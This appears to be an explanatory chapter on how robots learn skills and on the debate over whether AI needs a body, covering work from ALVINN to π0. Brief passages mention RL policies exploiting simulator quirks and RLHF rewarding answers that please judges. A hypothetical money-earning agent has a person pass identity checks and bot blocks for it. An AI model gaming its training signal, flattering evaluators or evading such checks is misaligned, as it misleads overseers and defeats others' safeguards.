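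Pomerleau fixed this by having his program shift each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, to show what the camera would have seen from elsewhere on the road. The program also corrected the steering direction for each shifted image. One moment of good driving thus produced 15 examples, 14 of which showed a recovery, without anyone having to drive badly.

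The network also began to forget how to handle bends during long straight stretches. To prevent this, the program kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced 15 at a time. It discarded the ten scenes the network handled best, plus five at random to stop the store from filling up with the driver's mistakes.

ALVINN generalized to new stretches of the same road and to different weather, but Pomerleau trained a separate network for each kind of road, such as a dirt track or a two-lane highway. The networks drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they reached a difficult junction. A hand-written German system was already driving at 60 miles per hour, but only on motorways. A later ALVINN reached 55 miles per hour on real highways in light traffic, according to VisionBib's *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*. Pomerleau planned to add maps and symbolic knowledge for choosing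 a route, a combination much like that used in the hybrid robots of the 1990s.

### From photographs to grasping

Every hidden unit in ALVINN had its own weight for every point in the image. This is wasteful for larger images, and learning to detect an edge in one corner doesn't help a unit detect edges in another. *Convolution*, which cheque-reading networks already used in the 1990s, applies one small set of weights at every position in the image. In a network that Google trained in 2016 on images of 472 by 472 pixels, a unit connected to every pixel would have needed 222,784 weights for each colour. The first layer used patches of 6 by 6 pixels instead, which need 36.

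In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a large convolutional network. The basic methods were decades old, but the team had fast graphics chips and more than a million labelled photographs. Within a few years, networks like theirs were the standard approach in computer vision. Roboticists could copy the network but had no comparable data, since a photograph of a cup does not show how to move an arm to pick it up.

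Krizhevsky then joined a team at Google that had robots collect the data themselves. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how between 6 and 14 robot arms made over 800,000 attempts to grasp household and office objects in two months. People only switched the robots on and changed the objects. Each robot checked its own success by testing whether its two-fingered gripper had closed completely and comparing pictures of the bin before and after it dropped whatever it was holding.

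The network took a camera image and a proposed movement, and estimated the probability that the movement would end in a successful grasp. To choose a movement, the program scored 64 random ones, kept the best six, and generated 64 more like them. It did three such rounds for each decision and made two to five decisions a second, so it could correct the arm if an object rolled away. It closed the gripper when the estimated chance of success from closing it immediately was at least 90% of the chance for the best movement. The robots succeeded in 10% to 30% of attempts at first, when they moved at random, and in about 70% by the end of the two months.

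Levine and colleagues then tested the network on objects it had never seen. They compared it with random movements, a hand-written program, and an "open-loop" version that learned from the same data but looked only once, before moving.

| Method | Failures in the first 30 grasps, removing objects from the bin | Failures in 100 grasps, putting objects back |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 72.5% | 69% |
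| Hand-written program | 50.8% | 35% |
| Learned, looks once | 33.7% | 43% |
| Learned, keeps looking | 17.5% | 20% |

The comparison with the hand-written program was not quite fair, because that program relied on a depth camera about a metre from the table, which could not make out small, flat objects. Many practical systems put a camera on the wrist instead. The comparison between the two learned versions is more informative. Continuous visual feedback roughly halved the failures, which supports Brooks's old argument that a robot should keep checking the world rather than trust a plan.

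The network also learned techniques that nobody had programmed. It gripped hard objects on both sides, but pushed a finger into the middle of soft ones such as sponges. Levine and colleagues did not expect it to generalize to very different robots, or to settings such as shelves, because it had been trained only on flat surfaces.

More data helped. When the team trained the network on roughly the first eighth of the attempts, it failed 47.5% of the time over 30 grasps. The failure rate fell to 36.7% with a quarter of the data, 25% with half, and 17.5% with all of it. Quadrupling the data roughly halved the failures. If that trend continued, getting down to about 1% would take some 200 million attempts, or more than forty years with the same robots. This estimate is rough because the later attempts were also better ones, but it shows why researchers wanted a faster way to gather experience.

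### A hand trained in simulation

Simulated robots are cheap, never wear out and can run faster than real time. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning will exploit its simulator's quirks and then fail on a real robot. OpenAI addressed this with *domain randomization*, training the policy in many slightly different simulations so that reality looks like one more variation. ALVINN's randomly drawn roads were an early form of the same idea.

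OpenAI used a five-fingered hand that had been on sale since 2005 but was so hard to control that few people used it. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained it to turn a block in its palm to one given orientation after another until it dropped the block or had succeeded 50 times. The policy earned a small reward for each reduction in the remaining angle and 5 points for reaching the target, and lost 20 for dropping the block. In each simulated attempt, the program varied masses from half to one and a half times their measured values and friction by 30% either way, and added delays and random pushes.

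Randomization made the task much harder to learn. The policy needed about a hundred years of simulated experience, which took 50 hours to generate, compared with about three years, generated in an hour and a half, without randomization. On the real hand, though, the policy trained with every randomization achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row over ten trials, while the one trained without any had a median of zero.

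Memory also helped, because a policy that kept a record of recent events could adapt to the particular physics it was facing. A version without memory had a median of only 3.5. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its internal state predicted with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

A large gap remained between simulation, where the median was 50 rotations, and the real hand, where individual trials ranged from one to 50. The hand failed with a ball after a few rotations. It also broke often, which Andrychowicz and colleagues called one of their main challenges. The hand had touch sensors, but the team did not use them because their readings were too hard to simulate.

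The next task was a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used an existing program, the Kociemba solver, to calculate the moves that would solve the cube. The neural networks had to interpret images of the cube and carry out each move with the fingers, either by turning the top face or by flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

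Choosing the randomization by hand had taken months, so the team automated it. Training began with a single simulation based on measurements of the real hand. The program regularly set one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. The range widened if the policy did well and narrowed if it did badly. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is about 9.8). Training on the cube took several months of computing and the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience.

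Akkaya and colleagues gave each policy ten trials on the real hand. When sensors in the cube measured its face angles, the best policy completed a scramble of 15 face turns in 60% of trials and one of 26 turns, the most any cube can need, in 20%. When the system had to estimate the face angles from camera images as well, the success rates fell to 20% and zero. Policies trained for two weeks, with either hand-chosen or automatic randomization, never completed even the 15-turn scramble.

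The hand was more reliable on each move than these figures suggest. The harder scramble needed 43 steps in a row, counting flips, so a 20% success rate implies that about 96% of steps succeeded, if every step was equally difficult. Because even a small failure rate per step adds up over a long task, the hand would need to succeed at about 99.8% of steps to finish nine times out of ten.

The vision network gives the clearest evidence that randomization worked. Trained without randomization, it misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomization, the errors were about 7 degrees in simulation and 8 degrees in reality. The best policy also worked at least some of the time when the team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though the team didn't measure how often.

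The skills were fragile in other ways. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 block-turning policy on their updated equipment, its median fell from 13 rotations to 2. Still, the experiments showed that a machine could learn a difficult physical skill without touching a physical object. This weakens the claim that learning requires a real body, though the policy did have a simulated body, which engineers had built using measurements of the real hand.

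### OpenAI leaves robotics

In October 2020, a year after the Rubik's cube result, OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research. In a statement to VentureBeat for *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, the company said that other approaches led to faster progress. It gave the example of reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer.

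Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who had led its robotics team, revealed the decision in June 2021 and gave fuller reasons in *What could make AI conscious?*, an interview for the podcast Gradient Dissent. The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data that its robots generated. But a lack of data was holding robotics back, while OpenAI had made great progress in areas where data was plentiful. Zaremba thought that *pre-training*, which for a language model means learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, now provided intelligence a hundred times more cheaply, but robotics had no comparable collection of data.

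The 13,000 years of simulated experience involved only one hand and one cube, and each new object or task would have needed a new simulation. Text from the internet, by contrast, covers an enormous range of subjects, and people had already written it for other reasons.

Zaremba said that he still believed in the team's approach and would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. But its goal was general AI, and he thought the approach lacked some components needed for that. His decision counts against the claim that work on bodies is a practical route to general AI, at least with the methods and data of 2020. However, it was one company's judgement, and VentureBeat suggested that money was also a factor, since robotics is expensive and language models already had customers. The technique remained in use after the team disbanded, and *DeXtreme* (2022) again trained a robot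 hand entirely in simulation, with randomized physics, to turn a cube.

By 2021, few roboticists doubted that a neural network could learn a single skill such as steering, grasping or turning a block. Getting one robot to learn many skills was harder, and the usual explanation was that collecting the data took too long. Zaremba thought progress might come from finding a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or from training powerful models on video and then teaching them to handle objects. He warned that video needed far more computing than text, and that a model large enough to understand it might be too slow to control a robot in real time.

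## Whether language models need a body: the argument since 2020

OpenAI gave up robotics in October 2020 and concentrated on language models. Earlier that year, two papers had argued that no system could learn what language means from text alone.

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a *vector*, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "red" and "orange", get similar vectors, but nothing in this process connects either word to a colour. Harnad had described a computer that could explain symbols only with other symbols, and a language model seems to have the same problem with numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) named this problem in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

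### The octopus on the telegraph line

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made their argument with a story in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegrams through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself.

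Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate. The octopus receives only the expressions, so it cannot learn their meanings however long it listens. Bender and Koller also argue that the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has no experience of the objects involved.

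This prediction failed. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and they retold the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. One reason the prediction failed is that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model is trained on the writing of millions, including instructions for building catapults.

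The claim about meaning still stands, but it is no longer a prediction. If the octopus can answer every question well, the castaways cannot tell from its telegrams whether it means what it sends. The story is also a weak argument for needing a body, because the octopus lacks a connection to what the castaways are talking about, and a camera on each island might provide one.

### What people leave unwritten

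The other paper, *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), made more specific predictions. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues arranged the sources from which a machine could learn language in five levels: a small collection of text, the whole written internet, sights and sounds, action in a world, and social life. Most language research at the time was at the second level, which they compared to trying to learn a language from the radio.

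Bisk and colleagues' main reason was *reporting bias*. People rarely write down what they expect everyone to have seen or felt, so text has gaps where experience is most widely shared. One of their test questions was whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee. They expected even a system that had watched endless video to fail, because it had never learned by throwing things how speed and shape produce lift.

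Another question was whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Text may show that oranges and baseballs both roll. Video may also show that an orange gives way when squeezed, but it could mislead about how much force that takes, since people treat baseballs roughly. Someone who has held all three knows that the orange and the baseball have similar weight and texture, while the orange and the banana both have a peel and can be eaten.

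Bisk and colleagues also thought language models were nearing the limit of what they could learn from text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, three models with between 1.5 and 17 billion weights scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. A model with 175 billion weights gained another 8 points but still got about a quarter of the test wrong. These results were a poor guide to the following years, when language models improved enormously. The paper that posed the frisbee question is now on the internet, where models can be trained on it, so that question has also lost much of its value and a fair test needs new ones.

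The body that Bisk and colleagues asked for need not be physical, so an agent in a simulated house or maze can count. Their condition is that nobody could list all the learner's possible actions and all the consequences of those actions. This rules out a program that only plays chess, but arguably admits one that can write and run arbitrary code.

### Learning causes by acting

Someone who acts can learn things that an observer cannot. Suppose a barometer reads low on 30 days out of 100, and a storm follows on 27 of them. It reads high on the other 70 days, and a storm follows on 7. An observer can predict a 90% chance of a storm after a low reading and a 10% chance after a high one, but cannot tell from these figures what would happen if someone forced the needle down every morning. If the needle caused storms, they would come on about 90% of days. In fact air pressure causes both the readings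 and the storms, so storms would still come on 34 days in 100. Someone who can move the needle could find this out within a few days.

In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that language models learn which things occur together in a sequence, but not which cause which. In their view, scaling up models that learn from fixed data will not produce general AI. They want agents that keep learning from the results of their own actions and have a stake in their own survival, because only such an agent would care whether its beliefs were true.

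Embodiment advocates' best-known evidence is a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. One kitten could move a carousel, while another could only ride in it. Both saw the same things, but only the active kitten developed normal vision. This is good evidence that kittens need to act for their vision to develop normally, but not that a machine must act in order to see. Neural networks learned to recognise objects from labelled photographs without moving. The passive kitten also had a body, but it lacked a connection between its own movements and what it saw.

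The barometer example is also incomplete, because text contains explanations of air pressure and reports of experiments as well as counts of storms. A reader can therefore learn causes from other people's actions. The argument is stronger for questions that nobody has yet investigated, where the only way to learn is to try something.

Trying something may not require a body, however. Paolo and colleagues count an intelligent router as embodied because it senses, learns from and controls the traffic on a telecommunications network. They even consider programs that choose social media posts closer to embodiment than language models, because those programs learn from people's reactions. Brooks would call such systems situated at most. Despite its title, the paper mainly argues for interaction, and people who think a body is unnecessary could accept much of it.

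### Every known intelligent creature

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which grew out of an August 2025 workshop, adds octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to its argument from nature, but more animal examples do not establish what machines need.

It defines embodied systems to include simulated ones that act on their surroundings, receive feedback and keep an identity over time. It also suggests that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. No experiment could test this suggestion unless there is a task that the actual kind can do and the simulated kind cannot.

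Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, add that because there is no accepted test for general AI, people must judge for themselves, and a system that had never succeeded in the real world would not convince them. They may be right about what would persuade people, but a system could be generally intelligent before anyone believed it.

A more useful proposal, from *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies*, is that eyes, ears, skin and muscles organise raw input into patterns from which a flexible brain can learn. The evidence is that newborn animals raised in controlled surroundings and artificial networks given first-person experience both learned to perceive objects. This suggests that a body is a good source of training data, which better supports the claim that bodies are a practical route to intelligence than the claim that they are necessary.

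### Referring to things at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can refer to things it has never encountered, as people do, by picking up words from others. Most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to a physicist who handled it.

They first distinguish *referential grounding*, the link between a word and the world, from several other things that researchers call grounding. A system might link "dog" to a stored image of a dog, to the word "pet", or to an entry in a database, and two speakers might agree on what they mean by the word. All of these connect one representation to another. Harnad's remedy of tying "horse" to stored sensory features does the same, and it does not explain what makes those features stand for horses.

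To show that rich sensations are not enough, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do throughout their lives. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But it would have no more direct contact with a football than a language model does, because both learn only from records that people left behind. The recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but that is a difference of degree.

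Coelho Mollo and Millière then take two conditions from the philosophy of mind. An internal state must carry information about a thing because of some causal connection, and it must have acquired the function of doing so through evolution or learning. Smoke meets only the first condition. It carries information about fire, but that is not its function, so it cannot be in error. Some cells in the visual part of the brain evolved to respond to edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge is in error.

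Language models meet the causal condition through the people who wrote their training text. The other condition is harder to meet, because a model that only predicts words can be wrong only about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models acquire the function of stating facts mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the answers partly by whether they are true, so a false answer becomes an error about the world.

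People reward answers they believe, even when those answers are false, which is a difficulty for this argument. If most judges share a mistake, training will reward it, and one could equally say that the model's function is to please the judges. The argument works better where something other than opinion checks the answer, for example when a program has to run or a proof has to pass a proof checker.

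Other critics question what the argument achieves. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the link to the world is the right thing to look for but says the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what use this link is if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately make no claim about understanding. But if they are right about the link, a system's words can refer to things without the system having a body, and the implants show that bodily recordings would not guarantee reference either.

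### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan take a different approach. They ask whether each of the four properties by which they define intelligence needs a body.

Motivation requires a ranking of situations as better or worse. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so a goal, a person's judgement or something else outside the symbols must supply one. Prediction needs no such ranking, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics. Understanding causes requires an environment with consistent rules, in which the agent can act and observe the results. Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and seek out the good ones. Programs without bodies have learned this way in chess and Go, and have discovered new algorithms.

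Ma and Narayanan then imagine a language model on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It keeps notes in files, writes its own tools, sells small programs and repairs to other people's code, and expands whatever earns the most. A cooperative person transfers the money, passes identity checks and gets it past websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas. This is a believable picture of intelligence without a body, but the agent still relies on a person's body whenever it needs one. That matters little for deciding who did the thinking, but it matters a great deal if general AI means a system that can do most of the economy's work.

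Their conclusion depends on their definition. They take five published definitions of intelligence and argue that a system with the four properties would satisfy all of them. One, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but none of the four properties requires a wide range. A program that teaches itself Go has all four, since it prefers winning to losing, predicts how a game will continue, learns what its moves lead to and improves with experience. But its only environment is a 19-by-19 board, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

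If we add a requirement for range, we have to decide whether that range includes kitchens and building sites, which is the old dispute about physical tasks. The argument does show, more narrowly, that none of the four properties in itself requires a body, so anyone who thinks general AI needs one must say which environments or tasks make the difference.

Ma and Narayanan think a system could learn physical intuition from images and sound, and they cite experiments in which networks learned about gravity from visual input. But they concede that this is extremely inefficient compared with having a body, and that physical experience may be the only practical way to get such intuition. They also concede that AI will probably arise first from embodiment. That now looks too generous for cognitive tasks, because software and formal mathematics are already consistent digital worlds, and systems without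 bodies have made rapid progress in both.

### What text preserves about the physical world

Several experiments test how much a system can learn about space, colour and touch from text. A common tool is the *probe*, a simple formula trained to extract a fact from a network's internal numbers. If a weighted sum of those numbers gives the latitude of a city, the network contains that information in an accessible form.

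In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the names of tens of thousands of places to Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They trained probes to calculate each place's latitude and longitude, and the probes also worked well on places left out of their training. Other probes could date historical figures, works of art and news headlines. The location probes did worse when whole countries were left out of their training. They tended to put places in roughly the right direction from each other but in the wrong position on the map.

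The information probably comes from text, since people mention nearby towns together and many web pages state where a place is. The probes show that a model contains coordinates, as an atlas does, but not that it could find its way around a town.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that come closer to testing use. Patel and Pavlick showed language models small grids made of text characters, with a few examples matching words such as "left" or "north" to positions. The largest model, GPT-3, could then apply related words that were not among the examples, even when the whole grid was rotated. After seeing colour names matched to the values screens use to produce them, such as red with 255, 0 and 0, it also gave good values for names it had not been shown. Smaller models could not generalize in this way to new grids.

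A model can learn how colours relate to each other without seeing any. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a structural match between the model's internal states and colours does not prove that those states stand for colours, because one can always find some way to match one set of things to another.

People blind from birth provide a human comparison. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to sort animals by appearance. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture. They disagreed most about colour, although sighted people find colour the easiest to put into words. Blind participants seemed to work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was and where it lived, rather than remembering descriptions.

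In later work, Bedny's group found that blind people understand how colour behaves. They expect two lemons, but not two cars, to be the same colour, and they apply the same reasoning to imaginary objects. So people can understand how something works without ever having sensed it, even if they miss some of the particular facts. The comparison with language models is limited because blind people have bodies and four other senses, so the findings don't show that a mind with no senses could do the same.

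*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023; final version 2025) provides the best experimental support for the case for bodies. Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The ratings covered features such as how emotional a word is, how strongly people experience the thing it names through each sense, and how much they use the hands, feet or mouth with it. The models agreed closely with people about emotion and other non-sensory features, but less closely about sensory features and movement.

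GPT-4, which had also learned from images, matched people's ratings more closely than GPT-3.5 did, including on touch and on how easily people can picture something. That fits Bisk and colleagues' prediction that sight would add what text leaves out. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and both models are now old. The ratings also measure agreement about words, so a model could rate "hammer" as people do without being able to use one.

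### Rules and shortcuts

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, centres his case in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) on the point that correct answers do not prove that a system understands why they are correct. His definition of general AI includes being able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. He thinks language models succeed through a vast collection of rules about words, without the understanding of the physical world that such tasks require.

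People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges are. A system could also reject it by learning that "fridge" does not occur in that position before "apple". With enough text, it could learn a similar rule for every such pair of words. Its answers would match a person's until it met a case its rules did not cover.

Spiegel's main example is a network trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers, which suggested that it had built a model of the game. Further analysis showed that it also relied on rules that hold in many games but not all, such as treating one square as empty if its name had not appeared before that of a neighbouring square. Spiegel adds that no description of a kitchen determines everything in it the way the moves of an Othello game determine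 the whole board.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for shortcuts directly in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) by training networks on directions from taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns. But when the team reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' answers, it included streets that do not exist. Networks trained on efficient routes also often failed when they had to take a detour, while a network trained on random wandering through the city handled detours much better.

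In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network that accurately predicted the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. They then trained it further to give the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The forces it gave instead fitted a strange formula, which differed between groups of solar systems. The network could predict orbits without having found the simple rule that produces all of them.

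These results count against the idea that good prediction guarantees understanding, but they are weaker evidence that a body would help. People watched the planets for thousands of years before Newton found the law of gravitation, even though they had bodies. Robots also learn shortcuts. ALVINN trained on artificial roads with only gentle curves and failed at a sharp bend. The taxi experiment suggests a more specific remedy: training on unusual situations. Agents can gain this experience by exploring for themselves, in a street or in a simulation.

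### Mathematics and software in 2026

AI systems have not needed bodies to do advanced mathematics or long software tasks. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). AI systems also often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

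These achievements refute the claim that abstract reasoning at the highest human level requires the reasoner to have a body. They also make it hard to believe that such systems merely repeat patterns in their training text, since that text contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A supporter of embodiment can still argue that people with bodies invented numbers, perhaps by counting on their fingers, and that the machines learned the results from them. Spiegel similarly complains that models learn from the finished products of human thought and not from the process that created them. This may be true, but it would mean that intelligence needs a body somewhere in its history, not that each intelligent system needs one.

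The record is weaker evidence that text alone is enough. In a Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models have become more multimodal since 2023 and that developers more often build them into systems that use tools. A model that writes code can run it and read the error message. If it writes a formal proof, a proof checker will accept or reject it. The model acts and receives a consistent response, which is the kind of grounding Ma and Narayanan mean. The successes of 2026 therefore fit their position at least as well as the view that a machine can learn everything by reading.

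Mathematics and software also suit AI systems unusually well, because a computer can check the results quickly. A system may do well there and still have trouble working out why a child is crying or why a cake has collapsed, because feedback on such questions is slow and ambiguous. Success in mathematics therefore does not show how well a system without a body would learn to answer them.

The necessity claim therefore needs a separate verdict for each thing that a body might be necessary for:

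| Does a system need a body to... | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| talk sensibly about physical objects? | No. Language models do this. |
| do mathematics or write software at a high level? | No. Systems without bodies do both. |
| learn causes by acting? | Not in digital environments. The physical world remains open. |
| mean what it says? | Disputed, with no agreed test. |
| acquire physical skill? | Open, and the answer depends on whether a simulated body counts. |
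| carry out physical work itself? | Yes, by definition. |

Knowing about a skill is different from having it. A language model can explain how to untie a knot, but the explanation does not specify how hard each finger should pull or what to do when the rope slips. OpenAI's robot hand learned such details by practising in simulation, which counts against the claim that a body is necessary if the body has to be physical. Bisk and colleagues and *NeuroAI and Beyond* accept simulated bodies, so on their view the hand's training is an example of learning through a body.

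## Robot models built on language models, 2022 to 2026

Language models output words rather than the numerical commands that motors require, so Google's SayCan, published in 2022, left motor control to other software. It had a library of several hundred skills, such as picking up a sponge. A language model rated how useful each skill would be for a person's request, and a second network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current position. The program multiplied the two figures and chose the skill with the highest result. If a sponge would be very useful (0.8) but was out of reach (0.1), picking it up would score only 0.08, and the robot might drive to the counter first. On 101 requests, the system chose a sensible series of skills 84% of the time and completed it 74% of the time.

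The networks that moved SayCan's arm had learned from robot data alone, so they could not use what the language model had learned about an unfamiliar object. A vision-language-action model (VLA) handles both language and movement in one model. It usually starts as a *vision-language model*, a network trained on pictures and text from the web to write captions and answer questions about images. Like a language model, it turns each word or piece of a word, called a *token*, into a vector. An image encoder divides the camera picture into small squares and turns those into vectors too, so the network can process the picture and the instruction together. Because the network was built to produce text, it must then be adapted to produce movements.

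### Movements written as tokens

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind solved this problem in *RT-2* by writing movements as text. Each action is a string of eight whole numbers. The first controls whether the robot stops, the next three give the change in the gripper's position, the three after that its rotation, and the last how far the gripper opens.

Apart from the stop signal, the program divides the range of each quantity into 256 equal steps. Take a movement of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. It lies 1.30 above the bottom of the scale, and there are 128 steps to each unit:

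1.30 × 128 = 166.4

The value therefore falls in step 166, counting from zero. If the robot uses the middle of that step, it gets back 0.3008. The error is at most half a step, or about 0.004.

The network learns these numbers as it learned words, by predicting the next token. In one training example, the instruction "I'm hungry" leads to the plan "pick rxbar chocolate" and then to the action 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. Numbers near 128 are close to the middle of the scale, so most of this movement is small. When the network controls a robot, the program restricts it to tokens that stand for valid actions.

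RT-2's robot data came from 13 robots that Google had operated in an office kitchen for 17 months. Brohan and colleagues mixed it with the original web data, so that the network kept training on pictures and text while it learned to control a robot. They then ran about 6,000 trials. They mainly compared RT-2 with RT-1, a much smaller Google network trained on the same robot data without first learning from the web.

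| Success rate | RT-1 | RT-2 (55 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training data | 92% | 91% |
| New objects, easier / harder | 31% / 43% | 70% / 62% |
| New backgrounds, easier / harder | 71% / 9% | 96% / 48% |
| New surroundings, easier / harder | 26% / 14% | 63% / 35% |
| Average for all new conditions | 32% | 62% |

Web training made no difference to RT-2's success on familiar tasks but nearly doubled it in unfamiliar conditions. Size alone does not explain this gain, because a 5-billion-weight version without web training averaged only 9% success in new conditions. RT-2 was still far from reliable in a new place. It succeeded little more than a third of the time in the harder surroundings, which were just an office desk with monitors on it.

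Another test used instructions that depended on knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving a can to the picture of a particular celebrity. RT-2 succeeded in 60% of these trials and RT-1 in 17%. RT-2's lowest success rate was 25%, on instructions that required arithmetic to find the right place.

The web data did not teach RT-2 any new movements. Brohan and colleagues report that it was poor at grasping an object by its handle, wiping with a towel and folding. When a related, smaller model pushed a pen, the pen rolled off the table. RT-2 could pick up objects it had seen only in photographs, but it had to learn the movement itself from robot data.

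### Flow matching

Tokens are slow for delicate work because the network has to produce them one after another. A robot with two arms may need 14 numbers 50 times a second, or 700 numbers a second. The largest RT-2 model ran on a cluster in a data centre and produced only one to three actions a second.

By 2024, Sergey Levine, who had led Google's grasping experiment in 2016, was working with several former Google colleagues at a new company, Physical Intelligence. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes their first model, which generates all the numbers for a movement together. The model joins a vision-language model of 3 billion weights to a smaller network of 300 million, the *action expert*, which uses the larger network's internal state to produce the movements.

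The action expert uses *flow matching*, a method borrowed from image generators. It starts with random numbers and gradually moves them towards a suitable action. To make a training example, the program takes an action *a* from a demonstration, a random number *ε* (the noise) and a point *τ* between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 this is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated action. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the observation *o*, which consists of the camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. It must output the direction from the noise to the action. The training error is the average of

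‖v(a_τ, o) − (a − ε)‖²

where *v* is the network's output. (The paper prints the target as ε − a, but its own rule for generating actions only works with the sign reversed.)

Suppose the demonstrated action is 0.3 and the noise is −0.5. At τ = 0.25 the mixture is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × (−0.5) = −0.3, and the right output is 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8. When the robot is working, nobody supplies the action, so the program starts from noise and follows the network's output in ten steps. Each step adds a tenth of that output. If the network has learned this case perfectly, every step adds 0.08:

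−0.50 → −0.42 → −0.34 → −0.26 → −0.18 → −0.10 → −0.02 → 0.06 → 0.14 → 0.22 → 0.30

Training the network to output 0.3 directly would be simpler, but this fails when there are several good actions. If half the demonstrators passed to the left of a cup (−0.6) and half to the right (0.6), a network trained to minimize its average error would output zero, and the robot would hit the cup. Flow matching can produce either action, depending on the starting noise. Tokens can also represent both options, by giving each step of the scale its own probability, but they take longer to produce.

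### Why the models plan half a second ahead

π0 took 73 milliseconds to process three camera images and generate a movement on a consumer graphics card. At 50 actions a second, the robot needs a new one every 20 milliseconds. π0 therefore outputs a *chunk* of 50 actions, enough for one second. The faster robots carry out the first 25 while looking at nothing new, and then the network produces another chunk from fresh images.

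Chunks also give a robot fewer chances to drift away from what its demonstrations covered, the problem that Pomerleau had to solve for his van. In ten seconds, a robot that decides every action separately makes 500 decisions, and one that uses chunks makes 20. But the robot that uses chunks reacts later. If a cup slips just after a chunk begins, the robot may continue for almost half a second before responding. Levine's grasping experiment had already shown how much continuous visual feedback helps, so a chunk's length is a compromise between speed, smoothness and feedback.

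### From the laboratory to unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations from seven kinds of robot and on public data from other robots. They tested it ten times on each task and gave partial credit for unfinished work. With this training alone, it earned nearly perfect scores on folding a flat T-shirt and on the easier of two table-clearing tests. After further training on particular tasks, it earned more than half of the available points on every task in a harder group, which included assembling a cardboard box and packing eggs.

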